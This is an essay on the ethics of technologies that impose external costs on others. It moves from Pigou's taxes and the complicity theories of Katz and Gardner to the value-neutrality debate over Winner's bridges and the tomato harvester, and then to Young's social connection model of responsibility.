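# Using technologies that impose costs on others: complicity, careful use and abstention

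## What are external costs, and what does it mean to be complicit in them?

An external cost is a cost of making or using something that falls on people who are neither party to the deal nor compensated. Economists developed the idea to explain why markets produce so much pollution. Complicity is moral involvement in a wrong that is mainly someone else's doing. The concept comes from criminal law and moral philosophy, where the standard example is the accomplice to a robbery. Using an ordinary technology, such as a car or a phone, raises the question of complicity when the user knows that strangers bear part of its cost.

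### What one car trip costs other people

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts average fuel economy at 22.2 miles per gallon, so a 22-mile drive in an average American petrol car burns about a gallon (3.8 litres) and emits 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide from the tailpipe. The driver pays for the petrol. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper that compares fuel prices with the full cost of fuel, estimates the remaining costs. The figures below apply its per-litre estimates for petrol to this trip.

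| Cost | Per litre | This trip | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing and delivering the petrol | 80–90 cents | $3.00–3.40 | The driver |
| Climate damage | about 20 cents | about 75 cents | People everywhere, including later generations |
| Local air pollution | 10 cents or less in most countries | under 40 cents | People who breathe near the road |
| Accidents | less than the climate damage | under 75 cents | Other road users |
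| Congestion | over 65 cents | over $2.45 | Other drivers |

The climate cost is 8.9 kilograms multiplied by $85 a tonne, a price that economists dispute. The 65 cents for congestion is the congestion part of an ideal fuel tax, and it understates the cost of the delay. Black and colleagues multiply road costs by a factor that averages 32 percent for petrol, because many drivers respond to more expensive fuel by buying a more efficient or electric car, which takes up as much road as the old one. The average delay must therefore cost other people much more than $2.45, though driving on an empty road at four in the morning costs them almost nothing.

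Fuel duty already recovers some of this cost in many countries, but Black and colleagues find petrol underpriced in all 25 countries they compare, and by about half or more in ten of them. They estimate that fossil fuels worldwide were underpriced by $6.7 trillion in 2024, or 5.8 percent of world output, mostly because prices did not fully cover environmental costs.

These dollar figures don't directly measure moral weight. Estimated congestion costs are low in India, Ethiopia and Vietnam mainly because the method assigns a lower value to an hour of travel time there. It also values the risk of death by national income, so the estimated damage from coal smoke in India and Vietnam is modest even though people there breathe a lot of it. This may be a defensible way to set a national tax, but it is a poor guide to how badly a polluter treats the person downwind.

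### Pigou's tax and Kapp's complaint

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea of external costs its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One person, A, is paid to do something for B and in doing so harms others who have no practical way to make A compensate them. Pigou's examples include factory smoke that makes a town spend more on laundry and lighting, cars that wear out roads, and a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm. Because the people harmed have no contract with A, changing contracts would not help, so Pigou looked to the state, which can tax the activity. He cited Britain's petrol duty and car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads, as an incomplete application of the principle.

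With such a tax in place, the driver makes the trip only if it is worth more to her than its full cost, including the cost to strangers. This brings driving to the right level, but it does not by itself help the strangers. If the treasury spends the money elsewhere, the man with asthma beside the ring road still gets no compensation, and his cost is still external on the definition above.

*The History of Pollution ‘Externalities’ in Economic Thought* (Clive Spash, 2021) cites a later book in which Pigou wrote that the right rates were extraordinarily hard to determine and that he knew of no capitalist government that had tried. Spash prefers the account of the economist K. William Kapp, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1950. Kapp objected to treating harm as an unlucky by-product. A firm that exposes its workers and neighbours to fumes instead of fitting a filter has lower costs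 than a rival that fits one, so competition rewards firms for pushing costs onto others, and they do it on purpose. Kapp did not think this was unique to capitalism. Soviet managers who had to compete on results had the same incentive, and so did town councils that courted dirty industry for the tax income.

Spash writes as Kapp's advocate, and deliberate cost shifting does not fit every case. The motorist in a traffic jam did not plan the jam and gains nothing from other people's delay, whereas the firm without the filter gains by leaving it out. Both impose external costs, but only the firm looks much like a principal wrongdoer, the person or organisation that commits the wrong to which others may contribute. The term "external cost" therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has done wrong.

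External costs are also too common to serve as a test of what a decent person may use. Spash recalls a 1969 argument by Robert Ayres and Allen Kneese that, because mass is conserved, whatever goes into production and consumption comes out again as residue somewhere. Someone who refused to use anything with an external cost would have to give up almost everything.

### Pollution, wrongs in production, and shifts of power or income

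Every litre of fuel that anyone burns adds to the exhaust in the air. A driver releases exhaust directly, so she is one of its physical causes. People disagree about whether one litre among billions does harm that matters, and about what she ought to do if it does not.

Forced or dangerous labour raises a different problem, because by the time the goods reach a shop the harm is in the past. Corey Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines a trader, Bob, who tells a customer that slaves he owns abroad, many of them children, made the embroidered dresses on his cart. The customer enslaves no one. If she has done anything wrong, it lies in her connection with Bob. Nor does Pigou's remedy carry over, since nobody thinks that slavery becomes acceptable once the seller pays the correct duty on it. (Dangerous work is a mixed case. A miner who freely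 accepted the risk for good pay is party to the deal, and one who had no other way to eat is party to it only on paper.)

New technologies can also cause people to lose income or power. Railways ruined canal owners, but Pigou thought it a fallacy to count that ruin among the social costs of railways. He argued that when a better method lowers a price, the old producers lose what their customers gain. The new method takes over some of the old one's output only when it can sell below the old one's running cost, and then buyers gain at least as much as the old producers lose. He concluded that society has no overall loss to tax. Economists now call such effects pecuniary externalities, meaning that they work through prices.

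This is hard to fault as arithmetic about totals, but it treats a pound lost by the canal owner as cancelled by a pound gained by the shipper. The canal owner may accept the sum and still ask whether the result is fair. Power is even harder to account for in this way. If most of a town starts driving and the bus company cuts its routes, a woman too old to drive comes to depend on her neighbours for lifts, and she gets no lower price in exchange. Her complaint is about her standing in the town, and measuring one driver's exhaust more exactly would not address it.

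### Who answers for what

The people who design, make, sell, regulate and use a technology control different parts of the harm it does. With local air pollution from petrol, much of the harm can be outside the driver's control. Black and colleagues estimate that this pollution costs about 10 cents a litre or less in 20 of their 25 countries, mostly because emission standards are strictly enforced, and more than 20 cents in China, Russia and Mexico. A considerate driver in Mexico may therefore still do at least twice as much of this damage per litre as a driver in one of those 20 countries. A litre of petrol emits much the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it burns, so that harm depends on how much is burned. The engineers who determine the car's fuel economy, the company that decides which models to promote and the driver who decides how far to go all affect that amount.

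People arguing about users also tend to confuse four judgements: that an outcome is bad, that an act is wrong, that a person is blameworthy, and that a person has a duty to help put things right. Suppose that a nurse drives those 22 miles to a night shift because no bus runs. The outcome is slightly worse for other people. Her act may be a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other reasons may outweigh that. Here her patients' needs surely do. Nobody would blame her. She might still owe something, as Pigou's motorists owed petrol duty for the roads they wore out, even though charging them did not require anyone to think that driving was wrong.

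Blame requires some knowledge and a fair chance to do otherwise. When someone causes harm without being to blame, it is usually because they lacked one of these. Katz describes a shopper who buys from a website that promises fair-trade clothes. The site is a scam that resells dresses from a company that exploits its workers, so her money still reaches that company. Katz gives two answers to whether she is complicit. In the main argument, a person who could not have known is complicit but not responsible for being so. In a note on this case, the shopper becomes complicit only if she finds out and keeps buying. The choice of label matters little as long as we separate what her money did from whether she is to blame.

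A person with a justification did the right thing on balance, while a person with an excuse did wrong but is not to blame. Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, an introduction for general readers, treats blameless complicity as a contradiction in terms. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this sets aside people like the undercover police officer who helps a gang in order to stop it. The reviewer adds that people who are still deciding what to do need to know whether the act would be justified, and that an excuse doesn't help them decide. This also applies to someone considering whether to buy a plane ticket.

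### The getaway driver

Katz illustrates complicity with a bank robbery. Bill robs the bank. Andy, who knows about the robbery in advance, draws him a floor plan, and Alice drives him to a safe house afterwards. Neither Andy nor Alice robs anyone, but both could face charges of aiding and abetting. Katz takes the conditions for complicity from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. The helper's act must contribute causally to the wrong, and it must not be involuntary or accidental. The helper must also have believed, or had good reason to believe, that the other person was doing wrong and that the act would contribute. Anyone who meets these conditions, even minimally, has a case to answer, though the act may still not be wrong all things considered.

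Small changes to the story show what each condition does. If Bill steals Alice's car while she is in a shop, her car helps him but she does nothing. If she drives a taxi and takes him for an ordinary fare, she contributes without knowing it. If she has seen the mask and the bag and drives him anyway, she is complicit. If she belongs to the gang and shares its plan, complicity is too weak a word. According to the online notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the two philosophers count such a driver as a co-principal, on the same level as the people holding the guns.

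Timing also matters, because Alice arrives after the robbery. If Bill went in because he was counting on the lift she had promised, her promise helped bring the robbery about. If she merely happened to pass, she helped him escape, and the reviewer of Mellema's book would call her complicit in a second wrong, evading justice, but not in the robbery. Similarly, a shopper cannot contribute to the labour that has already gone into a dress, but she can contribute to the next batch, or be one of the customers the maker was counting on when the work began.

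John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices differ from principals because they make a difference to the world through what a principal does. By that test, a motorist is not an accomplice to her own exhaust, because she puts it into the air herself, but she may be an accomplice to wrongs that the oil company commits with her money. Gardner is also wary of calling everyone who profits from an old wrong complicit, such as companies that make higher returns because a country built its infrastructure with slave labour. He thinks these companies arguably compound the wrong, but that calling this complicity can mislead. Other philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere, and some count a person as complicit for joining in even if her part changed nothing.

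The getaway case is easy because there is one robber and one driver, and the driver knows what the lift is for. Someone who fills a tank or buys a phone is one of millions, has only a rough idea of the harm, and wants the thing for ordinary reasons. Does using the technology make that person complicit in the harm, or responsible for it in some other way? If so, how should they choose between harm minimisation (continuing to use the technology while reducing, compensating for or campaigning against the harm) and abstention (giving it up)?

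## Is any technology neutral?

Many people would answer the question about complicity by saying that a technology is only a tool, and that what matters is what people do with it. Philosophers call the general form of this answer the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that we can judge the uses of a technology morally or politically, but never the technology itself. A knife can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one, and on this view neither use makes the knife itself good or bad.

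Someone who thinks technology is neutral denies only that a car is itself good or bad. She can still accept that a car trip costs strangers several dollars in delay, accidents and exhaust. She would attribute those costs to driving, and she can hold drivers, carmakers and governments responsible for them.

### Pitt's challenge

Engineers and the general public often take neutrality for granted, but few philosophers have argued for it. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises and attacks both. The first premise is that if artefacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, we must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that we can't do this. The argument concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially.

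To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the drawings for a road bridge that someone says embodies racism, and asks the accuser to point to the racism. She can point to the number for the bridge's height. But the drawings contain many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the paper distinguishes the numbers that express prejudice from the rest. All anyone can see on the finished bridge is stone and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and the students may see in it everything good about the university.

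The claim that technology involves values is trivially true in the sense that every decision involves values. An engineer who chooses a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has weighed money against safety, and the ceiling reflects her choice. The same is true of anything else people decide, so this tells us nothing specific to technology. Pitt also worries, on moral grounds, that people who talk of values in machines can blame the machine for what they chose to do with it.

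Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that Pitt's conclusion is strong. Because Pitt says that artefacts *cannot* embody values, a single counterexample would refute him, even one that is merely possible. But a counterexample would show only that some technology is not neutral, and cars and phones might still be neutral.

### The bridges and the moulding machines

The best-known case against neutrality is much older than Pitt's defence of it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner defined "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within them. His test is therefore easier to meet than Pitt's. Winner has to show that a thing's design, or the decision to have it at all, helps to determine who has power over whom, but he does not have to find a value in its physical materials.

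Winner's first example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, outside New York. Some have as little as nine feet (2.7 metres) of clearance at the kerb, and the buses of the time were twelve feet tall. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, was responsible for them. Winner relies on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, according to which Moses built low on purpose to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who usually used public transport. This would reserve the parkways for white car owners and make it hard for others to reach Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

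The second example comes from Cyrus McCormick II's reaping machine factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, while he was fighting the iron moulders' union, he put pneumatic moulding machines into the foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. The new machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised the union. He gave the machines up after three years, and by then the union was finished.

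A defender of neutrality can fairly reply to the McCormick story that the owner used the machines to break a union, much as he might have used hired guards, and that the same machines could have helped a foundry with no skilled moulders to hire. The political act was mainly the purchase. The bridges support Winner's argument better because, if the story is true, their shape keeps excluding people whoever runs the parks and whatever they think about race.

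### The tomato harvester

Winner thought an artefact could have politics without anyone intending it. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, pavements, buildings and plumbing fixtures shut them out of public life. Most of this exclusion came from long neglect, and designers changed a wide range of things once campaigners had raised the issue.

His main example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began working on in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants in a single pass, shakes the fruit loose and loads it into containers that hold up to 25 tons. Crews of pickers used to go through each field three or four times. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, the researchers also bred hardier tomatoes, which were less tasty. Studies estimated that the machine saved five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand.

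Each tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on a very large farm. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s, on one estimate, mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry. Lawyers for a group of farm workers and others sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests at the expense of nearly everyone else in rural California. The university replied that this reasoning would require it to drop all research with any practical application.

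Nobody seems to have accused the engineers of planning this. Two researchers who studied the controversy, William Friedland and Amy Barton, expressly cleared them of wanting to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the outcome to decades of public agricultural research that favoured large agribusiness, which made it fairly predictable who would gain from the next invention.

The number of growers fell between the two dates, but that does not show how many would have left without the harvester. Even so, a harvester at that price was plainly more useful to some farmers than to others. By Pigou's arithmetic, the harvester, like the railways, may well have produced more gains than losses. Winner objects to who bore the losses and to the part a public university played, and a larger total gain does not answer that objection.

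Winner argues that people choose whether to have a technology at all, and then choose its details, such as the electronic sorters that changed the harvester's effect on the balance of wealth and power. They have the most options for both choices at the start. Later, money, equipment and habit hold the early decisions in place, and Winner compares those decisions to laws that last for generations. Shoppers buy tinned tomatoes long after both choices were made.

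### Technologies that need obedience

With the bridges and the harvester, a different design or setting could have changed the result. Some writers have claimed that for certain technologies neither change would make a difference. Friedrich Engels argued against the anarchists in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships all need workers who obey the people in charge, and would still need them after a revolution.

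Winner separates two claims that people tend to confuse in arguments like this. A technology may *require* certain power relations, as a car requires wheels, or it may only be strongly compatible with them. Advocates of solar energy, for example, say that small, scattered installations suit a democracy but don't guarantee one. Winner also asks whether the power relations hold among the people who operate the technology or across society as a whole.

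The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular kind of authority. Any state that keeps one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must put the people who handle it under a rigid, closed chain of command. Winner says that democracies must try to stop the habits of that system from spreading into the rest of public life, so he evidently thinks they have some chance of succeeding.

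Winner fears that the security measures surrounding nuclear power will spread into the rest of society. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists and criminals might try to steal it, giving governments a reason to vet workers, tap telephones and plant informers. Winner cites a 1975 legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. If plutonium were stolen, Ayres thought, the case for turning the country upside down to recover it would be overwhelming. This is a forecast, and it depends on the use of recycled plutonium. Winner concedes that such measures are not strictly required, because people build and maintain these systems. But he argues that once the plants are running, each new security measure will seem compelling and people will dismiss anyone who objects as a dreamer.

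Winner is more cautious about ordinary industry. The business historian Alfred Chandler had documented that American railways came to need layers of professional managers because small family firms could not run them safely. Winner takes this as good evidence that big technical systems suit hierarchy, but he leaves open whether they need it. Others had cited Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that they don't need it. Even a ship, which needs a captain and an obedient crew at sea, needs only a caretaker in dock.

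### Miller's test, and a park bench

Miller claims that artefacts are part of the normative order, the things we can judge as right or wrong, just or unjust, because of their material properties. He begins with what a value is. Pitt defines it as the kind of endorsement of a state of affairs that moves someone to act. A bridge can't endorse anything, so this definition comes close to guaranteeing that technology is neutral. Miller prefers to call a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

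He then offers a test with three conditions:

- The artefact has a function that is value-laden.
- It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
- Those features have no other reasonable justification.

An artefact that meets all three conditions embodies the value. We find that value by asking why the feature is there. Miller compares this to physics, where nobody could see evidence of electrons in how water drops behave near a charged plate without a theory to interpret it.

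One of Miller's examples shows how much depends on the last condition. Some city benches have high bars that divide them into single seats, so that homeless people cannot lie down on them. Miller takes this to be the bars' purpose and concludes that the bench embodies a value hostile to homeless people. But a council might say that the bars help older people to stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the bench fails the test for embodying the hostile value, even if every councillor privately wanted rough sleepers gone. If it is a pretext, the bench may pass. We can't learn which it is from the bench itself. We might learn it from the minutes of the council meeting, but Pitt could then say that the value we found was in the councillors.

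Other artefacts are harder to call neutral. Heyndels mentions benches with spikes to keep homeless people off. Miller's gravest example comes from Eric Katz (not the Corey Katz who wrote about Bob's dresses), who studied the furnaces in Nazi death camps. No decent purpose explains furnaces that both had extra chambers to speed up the burning and let people's ashes mix because there would be no burials.

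Miller concludes that it would be wrong to build things like death camps even in the most desperate emergency. He thinks someone who believes technology is neutral would have to weigh a death camp's good uses against its bad ones. This is unfair, because that person can say that designing a place for mass murder is itself a terrible act.

Heyndels thinks Miller's conclusion is right but his argument for it is poor. Miller argues, for example, that artefacts can have values without those values being identified, because people often fail to notice them. But a value that is hard to notice is still identifiable, so Pitt's first premise stands. According to Heyndels, Pitt's mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. We cannot tell that a hammer is bad from its mass and shape alone, because we also have to know what hammers are for. Biologists find out what a heart is for by investigation,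 and we can find out in the same way that a Dutch sea dike exists to protect people from floods. Anyone who understands that has already identified the value of safety in the dike.

This is the better answer to Pitt's demand to see the value, though it may not change his mind much. He can reply that the dike has its function only because people intend and use it that way. The two sides would then agree about the dike, the flood and the engineers, and differ mainly over where to locate the value.

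Miller's most useful point, which also answers the charge of triviality, is that built things outlast the opinions of the people who built them. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled passengers. Doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and cables, even if City Hall fully supported the change. The argument does not depend on anyone having disliked disabled people, since the staircases shut out wheelchair users regardless of why they were built.

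### The trouble with the bridges

Miller accepts Winner's account of the Long Island bridges for the sake of argument, and many other writers have accepted it without qualification. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the account to Caro, whose version rests on two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, is the source for the claim that Moses ordered the bridges built too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a planner, told Caro that he had measured one bridge at eleven feet and known at once what Moses had done. He knew the height of the bridge but only guessed at the motive. Joerges found no earlier evidence of the motive, and Koppelman's conversation with Caro took place almost half a century after the event.

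Joerges also found an innocent explanation for the low bridges. Parkways across the United States were closed to buses, lorries and other commercial traffic, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. American engineers told him that there was no reason to pay for extra height on a road that buses could not use. Long Island also had a dense network of ordinary roads, so Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many other routes, but Jones Beach still stayed white.

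None of this clears Moses. Joerges himself calls him an undemocratic scoundrel who did worse things elsewhere, and Moses did veto the railway branch, although people disagree about why. The ban on buses doesn't rule out the ugly motive. A new administration could lift a ban much faster than it could raise two hundred bridges, so someone who wanted to keep buses out for good had a reason to build low even with the ban in force. Still, the case for that motive depends on one engineer's recollection.

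If Joerges is right, the bridges fail Miller's test. The ban and the cost of building higher reasonably justify the bridges' height, so the test doesn't show that they embody racism, whatever Moses felt. Miller's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so he could still argue for that conclusion in another way. His point about durability holds in a weaker form, since the ban keeps buses out now but the bridges would do so if it were lifted.

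Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, thought it was a mistake to search for the facts behind the bridge story. They called it an urban legend that no discovery about Moses's true intentions could ever settle, and they held that artefacts are ambivalent by nature. Woolgar had complained in 1991 that stories like Winner's pick out one effect of a technology as the definitive one, when its effects are often in dispute. On this view, Winner had no special authority to say what the bridges meant. Joerges (1999) quotes Woolgar and Cooper's argument in *Scams Cannot be Busted* in order to answer it.

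One answer is that an object's physical form limits how people can interpret it. Miller remarks that nobody could take a dingy set of a dozen bleachers for a symbol of a university's love of football. Joerges relays reports of buses that had their roofs torn open when they tried to pass under Moses's bridges. He also argues, against Woolgar and Cooper, that endless ambivalence is no use to politicians, experts and users who have to do something about a bridge, because they need an account of it that they can more or less agree on.

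In Joerges's rival theory, power comes from rights over a thing, and hardly ever from its form. What matters about a building or a road is who may legitimately use it. The parkways fit this well, because a rule kept the buses off. The subway doesn't fit, because stairs stop a woman in a wheelchair who has every right to board the train.

### What remains of Winner's essay

Joerges considers the bridges Winner's only immediately plausible example of a designer building a social aim into an object. Without them, the McCormick machines are a weak substitute, for the reason already given, but spiked benches are an adequate one. Heyndels adds that an invented bridge would refute Pitt just as well as a real one would. This is logically correct, but an invented bridge can't show how often people design such things. Losing the bridges doesn't affect the examples of the harvester and the bomb, because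 neither depends on a hidden motive.

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that philosophers of technology have misread Winner's essay by isolating it from his other work, and so tend to take one object at a time and ask what it does to particular groups. In a 1983 paper, "Technologies as Forms of Life", Winner had asked a broader question about what happens when telephones, cars and electric light become so much a part of life that people can hardly imagine living without them. Longo and Coeckelbergh think philosophers should return to this question, which they take to be about the conditions in which people come to have political relations at all. The essay supports them on one point, since Winner himself ties its conclusions to the "forms of life" idea in the version he included in his 1986 book.

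As evidence, then, whether a particular bus could pass under a particular bridge matters less than whether a whole region comes to take driving for granted, as in the town whose bus company cut its routes. This can happen without anyone intending it. Longo and Coeckelbergh nevertheless present the bridges as a case of racist segregation and do not discuss the dispute about the facts.

They also doubt that bridges are a good model for social media algorithms. A bridge can shut people out consistently because it stays the same, but a recommendation system keeps adjusting to what its users do, so engineers don't settle its effects on public life when they design it. They grant that platforms have stable parts too, such as moderation policies, but give these less weight.

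### Uneven effects, built-in intentions and required power

That technologies have uneven effects is the weakest of the claims against neutrality and the best supported. The harvester helped large growers more than small ones and cost pickers their work. Subway stairs are no obstacle to most passengers and a complete one to some. Pitt could grant all of this, since he denies only that the artefacts contain values. But it does damage the everyday version of the neutrality thesis, in which harm comes from misuse. A commuter who drives to work uses the car exactly as its makers intended, and other people still breathe the exhaust. (Whether she is to blame for that is another matter.)

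The claim that designs carry intentions is true of some designs, such as the dike, the spikes and the furnaces, whose features nobody could explain without mentioning their purpose. These examples refute the strict thesis that no artefact can embody a value, unless one insists that values exist only in people's heads. But the claim is not true of technology in general, and a designer's intention is often hard to prove, as the argument over Moses shows. The claim also has little bearing on car exhaust, which no designer set out to inflict on anyone.

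The strongest claim, that some technologies require certain power relations, has firm support in only a few cases. It holds for the atomic bomb, within the organisation that guards it. Winner's evidence shows that hierarchy suits railways and factories, but not that they require it. For nuclear power, he offers a reasoned prediction about civil liberties, but its weakest part is the step from how people must run a plant to how a whole country must live. If that step holds for some technology, no improvement in the design will remove the objection, and the only choice left is whether to have the technology at all.

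## If a technology is not neutral, are the people who use it to blame?

Someone who has stopped believing that technology is neutral may go on to draw a conclusion about the people who use it. Take the town whose bus company cut its routes, leaving a woman too old to drive dependent on her neighbours. The reasoning would run like this:

1. Cars, as this town uses them, sustain a power relation in which people who can't drive depend on people who can.
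2. That relation is unjust.
3. Anyone in the town who drives helps to sustain it.
4. So anyone in the town who drives is blameworthy.

The evidence against neutrality supports only the first two steps, which concern cars and the town. A researcher could establish both from bus timetables, a map and a view about what a town owes its older residents, without knowing anything about a particular driver. Winner's evidence on the tomato harvester is likewise not about the people who ate tinned tomatoes.

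If a technology is not neutral, we should, if anything, be slower to blame its users. The user is the obvious person to blame when a tool is neutral, but when it is not, the fault may lie in the early choices that Winner stressed. A commuter who moved to the town last year made none of those choices.

### From using to helping, and from helping to blame

Step 3 is about individuals, so it needs evidence about what individuals do. It is plausible for the town, since every resident who switches from the bus to a car takes a fare away from the bus company. It is much less plausible for the New York subway, whose stairs keep out people in wheelchairs. A passenger who climbs those stairs every morning uses a technology that is not neutral, but it is hard to see how she sustains the exclusion. If she stopped travelling, that would not get a lift built, and there would be slightly less money to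 build one.

"Helps to sustain" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the driver helps cause the arrangement to continue, but then we have to ask whether one driver among thousands makes a difference that matters. Or it may mean that she gives the arrangement a kind of support by going along with it, however much or little she adds.

Even if step 3 is true, blaming the driver requires a further premise, that she had some knowledge and a fair chance to do otherwise. Lock-in, the hardening of early choices that Winner described, often takes that chance away. Once most households own a car, shops move to the ring road, employers expect staff to reach an industrial estate by six in the morning, and the bus loses still more passengers. Employers also choose the phones and software their staff use, and power companies choose the fuel that generates their customers' electricity. Ignorance and a lack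 of alternatives can reduce blame without removing it, and they don't apply to everything a person does. A woman who has to drive to work may also drive to the gym just because it is raining.

### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that people can bear some responsibility for an injustice without being to blame for it. On this view, even if users are not to blame, the injustice may still have something to do with them. Young's main example was the campaign against sweatshops. Activists handed out leaflets in front of Gap, Nike and Disney shops, telling customers that they bore some responsibility for conditions in factories on the other side of the world. Many people found this absurd, since others owned and ran the factories. Young agreed that customers were not to blame for the conditions, but she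 thought the activists were right that customers bore some responsibility.

The clothing trade divides responsibility among many parties. The American department store J.C. Penney, for example, bought Philippine clothes through an American importer, which sent the specifications to a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which organised a chain of small factories and home workers. The workers in such factories were mostly women, often as young as 13 or 14, and typically worked ten to sixteen hours a day in peak season. Their wages often came to less than 6 percent of the retail price. A factory owner could say that rivals would undercut him if he paid more, and the government of a poor country could say that it needed the jobs and had to compete with other poor countries for them.

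Young calls this structural injustice, meaning harm that many people produce by following accepted rules, with no single culprit. Her definition covers only harm that puts large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain power or plenty. Some individuals may still be guilty of particular wrongs, such as the crimes committed by thugs who beat workers and by the managers who hire them.

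For the thugs, Young keeps the usual approach, which she calls the liability model, of looking for a person or organisation whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm. She adds a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. "Responsibility" here means roughly what it does when we say that a teacher has responsibilities. It is a job someone has to do, and having it doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

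| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The culprits, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone whose actions feed the process, even if some are also guilty of crimes |
| Normal conditions | The wrong departs from them | They may themselves be unjust |
| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to punish or compensate | Mainly forward, to change the process |
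| Each person's part | Others can identify it | Nobody can separate it from the rest |
| How to discharge it | Accept the penalty or pay | Act together with others |

The table's point about normal conditions matters most for technology. Young's examples from the clothing trade include the fashion seasons, companies that spend more on advertising than on the people who sew, and unemployment so high that the worst job attracts several applicants. People break no rules by taking part in any of this, or by driving to the shops in the town, so anyone who looks only for rule-breakers will find nothing to object to.

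Young also has a practical reason for making responsibility forward-looking. Activists rarely asked for a bad factory to close, because two more were likely to open somewhere else. A single shopper could not improve conditions by refusing to buy, either. Young concludes that people can meet this responsibility only by organising, for instance by persuading others that the conditions are unacceptable and pressing governments and companies to change the rules.

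This makes the duty oddly independent of what a person buys. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, reads it as applying even to people who try to avoid sweatshop goods, because they too live within the structures that reproduce the injustice. By the same reasoning, a resident of the town owes the older woman some help in getting the buses back, even after selling the car. The woman shares the duty too. Young thinks that victims have the strongest interest in change and useful knowledge of their situation, though victims may need support from people who are better off where employers threaten or sack organisers.

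### Who owes how much

Young argues that people's responsibilities differ according to their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Power is influence over the process, so a large retailer should do more than a corner shop. Privilege is how much someone gains from the present arrangement. Risse (2011), reviewing Young's book *Responsibility for Justice*, explains that privileged people can change their habits more easily, so well-off shoppers have different responsibilities from poor ones.

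Interest means having something to gain from change, which gives the garment workers themselves a large responsibility. Collective ability is the capacity to act with others. A city council already has it, since it buys clothes in bulk and can pass rules. In April 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy clothing for its staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions.

These grounds can conflict. Beck's example is fossil fuel exporters, who have power and privilege but a strong financial interest in leaving things as they are on climate change. He finds the grounds too vague to show what anyone in particular should do, and reports that Young conceded something like this herself. They are more useful for comparing people's responsibilities than for deciding how much each person should do. For example, they make it clear that the council that withdrew a bus subsidy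 owes more than the motorist does, but not how many evenings the motorist should give up.

Acting for people without asking them can also harm them. *Reconceiving Responsibility* (Godoy, 2013) cites a 1990s ban on child labour in farms and textile factories, backed by the International Labour Organization. The ban left many children without an income overnight, and some went into sex work or more dangerous workplaces. Godoy concludes that people should not presume they have a responsibility for an injustice unless everyone involved acknowledges it. That goes too far, because it would give the factory owner a veto, but the example is a good reason to consult the workers before campaigning on their behalf.

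### Nussbaum's objection

Suppose a man has known about sweatshops for thirty years and has had the money and time to do something about them, but never has. On Young's account, he had a duty to act. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that people who never fulfil such a duty should at some point be guilty. As Beck reports the objection, Young separates guilt from responsibility so strictly that there is no way to blame people afterwards for failing to do what they should have done.

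Barry and Ferracioli (2013) make the same point in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* and add that a clean slate would be unfair and unwise. A government that had wasted its money on weapons could ask more generous governments to pay a larger share of the cost of improving conditions, because it now had less to spend. People who expected no blame for delaying would also have less reason to start.

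Young could reply that the man never failed to do any particular thing. Nobody can work on every injustice, so she leaves people a lot of choice about what to do. But people can still break a duty of this kind. A rich man may pass any given collecting tin without doing wrong, yet if he dies having given nothing to anyone, he has failed in his duty to give. Beck similarly argues that, with political duties, someone can deserve blame for doing nothing, or too little, even if it would be unreasonable to blame him for a specific omission. This answer is vague, though. We can't say in which year the man became guilty, and a neighbour who spent the same thirty years campaigning for buses may have ignored sweatshops without deserving any blame.

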